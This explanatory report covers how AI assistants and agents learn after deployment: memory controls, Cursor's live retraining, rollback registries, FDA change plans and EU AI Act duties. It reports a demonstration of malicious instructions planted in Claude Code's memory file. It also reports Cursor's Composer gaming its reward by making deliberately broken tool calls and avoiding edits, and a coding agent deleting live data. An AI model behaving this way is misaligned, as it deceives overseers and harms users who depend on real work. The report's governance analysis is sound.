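Deleting one copy of a lesson often leaves another. In ChatGPT, the user has to delete a saved memory and the chat it came from separately. To remove a fact completely, the user has to look through the summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up.

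Turning ChatGPT's memory off and on again can also bring back a lesson, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Similarly, the support assistant's nightly job could relearn a fault from old logs.

Claude's memory entries also last longer than the conversation they came from, unless the user deletes them or they expire under an employer's retention period. Gemini users may have to delete more than they want to. Google tells them to remove information that Gemini remembered from a connected app by deleting every chat that contains it. This also deletes documents and apps created in those chats, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

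None of the three makers documents a way to restore the whole memory to an earlier date. ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing memories, or reset it, which permanently erases them. They could export a copy before resetting and import it afterwards, but Anthropic describes imports as experimental and says Claude may not add some of the memories.

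Suppose 20 support workers use Claude through a company account, and one worker's memory contains the false refund rule. The worker can view and edit that memory, but the account's owner can't. The owner might find the rule in a data export, since exports include memory entries. But Anthropic doesn't log changes that members make to their own memories, so it would be hard to learn when the rule appeared or who else had removed a similar one. The owner can turn memory off for the whole company, which stops Claude from using the rule but doesn't delete it, and the worker can't delete it while memory is off. These limits protect workers' privacy, but they also make a personal memory a poor place to keep company procedures.

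The makers also publish little about what they test before they change how memory works. OpenAI's account of its June release describes tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. It describes no test of whether remembered material weakens refusals, the effect that Zhao and colleagues found in agents with harmless memories. Anthropic says it evaluates memory to help keep users safe, but its help page gives no results. Each user's stored memories also keep changing after any such test.

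### Memory files in Claude Code

Claude Code keeps what it learns in text files, which users can open in any text editor. People write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, which can apply to one project, one user or a whole organisation. The agent also writes its own notes about a project and loads the start of them in later sessions.

A project's CLAUDE.md is usually easier to roll back than the agent's own notes, because programmers tend to keep it with the source code under version control, software that records who changed each line and lets anyone on the team restore an older version. The agent's notes stay on the user's computer by default, so colleagues can't see them or their history of changes. To review the notes, a team first has to copy them into the shared project.

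Claude Code also saves checkpoints, which let a user restore edited files and the conversation to an earlier point. These checkpoints don't cover changes the agent makes by running commands, such as deleting a database. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development databases from its live ones only after a coding agent had deleted live data.

Attackers can tamper with an agent's memory file even when users can read it. Leshin and colleagues describe a March 2026 demonstration in which Cisco's researchers planted malicious instructions in Claude Code's memory file. The instructions changed the agent's behaviour across sessions and projects without any visible sign, because the agent treated the file as authoritative. The user could have opened the file at any time, but few people reread such files without a reason.

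### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor goes furthest of these products in learning from use, because it changes its models' weights. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor discussed below, reports that Cursor updates Tab, its code-completion model, several times a day. Cursor extended this approach to its coding agent, Composer, according to an account that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026.

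Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release more than 30 versions a week. Before each release, it runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. It also compares versions on live users. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waited 10.3% less time.

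The same account describes two ways Composer learned to cheat. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

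Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training than in a simulation, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. That is plausible for an agent that dodges its tasks, but complaints offer much less protection when users like the bad behaviour, as the refunded customers did, or can't see it. If a programmer keeps an insecure edit because it seems to work, the reward for lasting edits reinforces it.

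Cursor's post names no safety tests and doesn't say whether each version is compared with a fixed anchor as well as with the previous version. It also doesn't explain how Cursor would restore earlier weights or whether customers can stay on one version. Cursor presumably keeps old checkpoints, as any developer training this often would, but only Cursor could decide to return to one.

### Agent frameworks that people run themselves

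OpenClaw, Letta and Mem0 are open source, so a firm can run them on its own computers and read their code. The firm gets more control over memory than with any of the consumer assistants, but it also has to do more of the work itself.

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people use through messaging apps. It keeps its memory, instructions and skills as text files in a folder, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's identity and values. An operator can route messages from different accounts or channels to separate agents, each with its own folder. If a folder is under version control, the operator can recover any committed version of its files.

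Leshin and colleagues note that files like these can be edited by people, by agents (with or without being asked), and by any other program with sufficient access. They tested their scoring method on Hermes, a similar agent. A scheduled job looked for changed skills and scored how far each change pushed the agent towards seeking sensitive data. The highest-scoring edit let the agent log in to remote machines and create new ones, which is the kind of change a person should review. The method needs an earlier version for comparison, so they advise reviewing new skills by hand.

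They also suggest combining the scores into one risk for the whole agent. If skill i has a probability pᵢ of causing a violation and the skills are independent, the chance that at least one does is

R = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

An agent with 40 skills, each carrying a 1% risk, would have a combined risk of 33%, even if every skill looked acceptable individually. Because the combined risk approaches 100% as skills are added, Leshin and colleagues also propose a version that gives more weight to frequently used skills. Neither version has been checked against real incidents.

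Letta, which grew out of MemGPT, divides an agent's memory into labelled blocks. The operator can make a block read-only, so the support assistant could read the refund policy but not rewrite it. Letta's coding agent can also keep memory under version control. Mem0 attaches each fact to a user, an agent or a session, so software can restrict searches to the right one. It also records earlier versions of a fact, so staff can look up the old text and write it back.

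### Version registries for self-hosted models

A firm that hosts the model itself can control the weights as well. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can serve many LoRA adapters on top of one base model. Each request specifies which adapter to use, so the firm's router chooses the adapter and can log its name. vLLM can also load and remove adapters while running. Its developers warn that this is a security risk outside a trusted environment, because anyone with access to this feature could change the model's behaviour.

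A version registry keeps track of the adapters. MLflow, a common open-source registry, numbers every version of a model and can link it to the training run that produced it. Staff can give a version an alias, such as "live", and the serving software loads whichever version has that alias. To undo update 40, staff move the alias back to version 39 and reload the adapter. Only a few people should be able to move the alias, since moving it puts a version into service.

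A registry of this kind covers one part of the state Sₜ. It doesn't normally record which memory, router rules and instructions were in use with adapter 39. The firm can close this gap with a manifest, a small file written at each release that lists the exact version of every part:

| Part | Entry for version 39 |
|---|---|
| Main network | File name and checksum |
| Adapters | Ten registry numbers, one per product |
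| Router | Version of the rules |
| Memory | Name of that night's snapshot, with its search index |
| Instructions | Version of the policy text |
| Software | Versions of the serving program and tools |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes a model's weights, the code no longer matches, so staff can detect a base model that has changed but kept its name. Firms that rent a model can't calculate its checksum and have to rely on the supplier's dated versions.

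### How the systems compare

The table rates public documentation, not the quality of the controls. "Partly documented" means the maker describes a control with an important gap, or the operator has to supply part of the control.

| System | Routing | Memory | Diagnosis | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Partly documented: safety switching, without full rules | Documented: summary, saved memories, project scope | Partly documented: list of sources may be incomplete | Partly documented: history of saved memories on some plans |
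| Claude | Partly documented: safety checks can switch models | Documented: editable topics, project scope | Partly documented: links to past chats; members' edits not logged | Partly documented: export and experimental import |
| Gemini | No documentation found | Documented: saved facts, past chats, connected apps | Partly documented: source label may be wrong | No documentation found |
| Claude Code | Partly documented: separate helper agents | Documented: text files | Partly documented: session records on the user's computer | Partly documented: checkpoints miss the effects of commands |
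| Cursor's Composer | Partly documented: an automatic setting picks the model | Partly documented: written project rules; lessons from live use go into the weights | Partly documented: tests, live comparisons, monitoring | No documentation found for weights |
| OpenClaw | Documented: separate agents for accounts or channels | Documented: text files | Partly documented: session records | Partly documented: operator adds version control |
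| Letta | Partly documented: operator sets up each agent | Documented: labelled blocks, some read-only | Partly documented: records of the agent's steps | Partly documented: version control in its coding agent |
| Mem0 | Partly documented: searches limited by user, agent or session | Documented: separate facts | Partly documented: history of each fact | Partly documented: operator writes the old text back |
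| vLLM with MLflow | Documented: each request names an adapter | No documentation found for long-term memory | Partly documented: link from version to training run | Documented for registered models |

Memory is the best-documented capability, probably because users ask to see and delete what a product has stored about them. Failure diagnosis is the least documented. Several systems can show which sources contributed to an answer, but none has a documented way to replace one component and rerun the case. A firm that needs this has to build it, and can do so only where it controls the components.

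### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for longer than most other regulators. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would make frequent retraining impractical, so in December 2022 Congress let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

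In its guidance for AI devices, first issued in final form in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The right-hand column shows what each part might contain if the support firm wrote a similar plan.

| Part | What it contains | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, specific enough to verify | Retrain the product adapters monthly on conversations that staff have checked; leave refund decisions alone |
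| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against set criteria and deliver the update | Run the regression suite and fresh tests, compare with the anchor, release to 1% of customers first |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better answers about new products; weaker refusals, which the tests must rule out |

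The manufacturer can't release a change that fails the protocol's criteria. It also can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose, such as turning software authorised to measure the heart into software that diagnoses lung disease. The guidance allows changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals, but the manufacturer has to justify these in the plan too.

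The law has a rule similar to the anchor version. American manufacturers often get clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. Otherwise each new device could build on the changes accumulated in the last one.

Caption Guidance, heart-ultrasound software that the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example of a device with a change control plan. This let its maker plan future modifications before Congress had written such plans into law, and the FDA later highlighted it. The software tells the person holding the probe how to move it and recognises when the image is good enough. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and most of the scans were good enough for cardiologists to judge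 features such as the size of the heart's main pumping chamber.

This approach fits the support firm's adapters better than its memory, because staff can describe a monthly retraining in advance and test the result before release. They can't list in advance the notes that customers' conversations will produce, so a plan for memory would have to limit who may write notes, where the assistant may use them and what it may do based on them. Medical software also has a narrow purpose and, usually, a right answer to test against. A general assistant has neither, so a plan that covered everything it might learn would probably be too vague to verify.

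### What the EU AI Act says about systems that learn

The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act allows for adaptation after deployment, and several of the Act's provisions cover high-risk systems that keep learning. High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants or pricing health insurance, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. An ordinary support assistant is not high-risk, but its operator must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine.

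Article 15 addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its later input. Suppose hiring software learns from recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Recruiters mostly interview the people the software ranked highly, so it rarely learns when it was wrong about the others. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

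Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements of the EU AI Act. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a continually learning system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

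This is close to the FDA's idea, but the FDA reviews each plan before authorising it, while many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems. How precise the description must be is also unsettled. A description as vague as "the system will improve with use" would make the rule meaningless, and listing every future weight is impossible. A workable description would state what the system may learn from, which behaviours must not change, how far measured performance may move, and what happens if it moves further. The definition does not limit learning to weights, so a memory that alters the system's decisions could plausibly count too.

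After sale, providers must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still complies. The system must record events automatically, in part so that people can spot a substantial modification, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the system drifts slowly, six months of logs might not include the update that started the drift. Businesses that use the system must monitor it and tell the provider about risks.

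These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are strictest for the most capable models, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life, so the provider's duties still apply after an update. Another firm that modifies the model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

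The support firm would need more than 2,000 years of nightly training to reach that limit, a third of 10²⁵ calculations. This assumes it trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens a night, which would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations at a rough estimate of six per weight per token. The experiments on harmless memories and small adapters found changed behaviour after far less computation.

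### Will rules built on fixed models hold?

Wilf-Townsend argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Lawfare, December 2025) that many rules treat a model as a finished product. They use the computing power used in training to decide which models to regulate, and they rely on audits before release. If use can give a model new abilities or weaken its safeguards, computing power and audits become less reliable guides to its behaviour, and there may be as many models to regulate as there are users.

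Some commentators prefer to regulate the companies that develop AI instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would weaken this approach too, because a model could change in important ways after its developer had finished working on it. Today the large developers understand their models best and control what they can do. Continual learning could move that control to people who know much less about the models.

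In his example, a developer trains a model that doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually and unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent may have had no way to notice the change, and the developer, who could have noticed it, wasn't present when it happened.

Existing law divides some of this responsibility. If the tool priced health insurance in the EU, the software company would be the provider. Once the postponed duties apply, it would have to control feedback loops and monitor the tool after sale, and the insurer using it would have to monitor it too. California's law on the largest models, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version. The law also counts later training towards its computing threshold. The EU's new Product Liability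 Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Courts judging whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer that still controls the software can be liable for defects that arise after sale. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so victims of discriminatory pricing would have to rely on other laws.

These duties work best when a company runs the learning process, as Cursor does with Composer, and less well when a user downloads a model and lets it learn on a private computer. It is also unclear whether someone who changes a system merely by using it has "modified" it in the legal sense. If so, the insurance agent could become a provider under the AI Act.

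An opinion piece in Mint proposes a simpler division, modelled on electricity supply, in which the power company's responsibility ends at the household's meter. A developer would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. After that, businesses using the model would be strictly liable for the harm it did, however careful they had been. This would give them a strong reason to limit what their systems learn. But the maker of a learning system writes the rule by which it changes, whereas a power company doesn't redesign its customers' appliances. Strict liability for the support firm makes sense if the firm designed the nightly job and chose ratings as the reward, but much less if a supplier did both and gave the firm no way to inspect or reverse the result.

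Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, perhaps of each user's version, and for limits on how developers let their models change. He points out that monitoring each version could mean monitoring its user. A regulator inspecting what an assistant had learned from a patient or a lawyer would have to read much of what that person told it. Limits on the update process avoid some of this intrusion, because an inspector can examine the rules, tests and rollback procedure without opening anyone's memory. But that inspection would not reveal a harmful behavior that only one user's history had produced.
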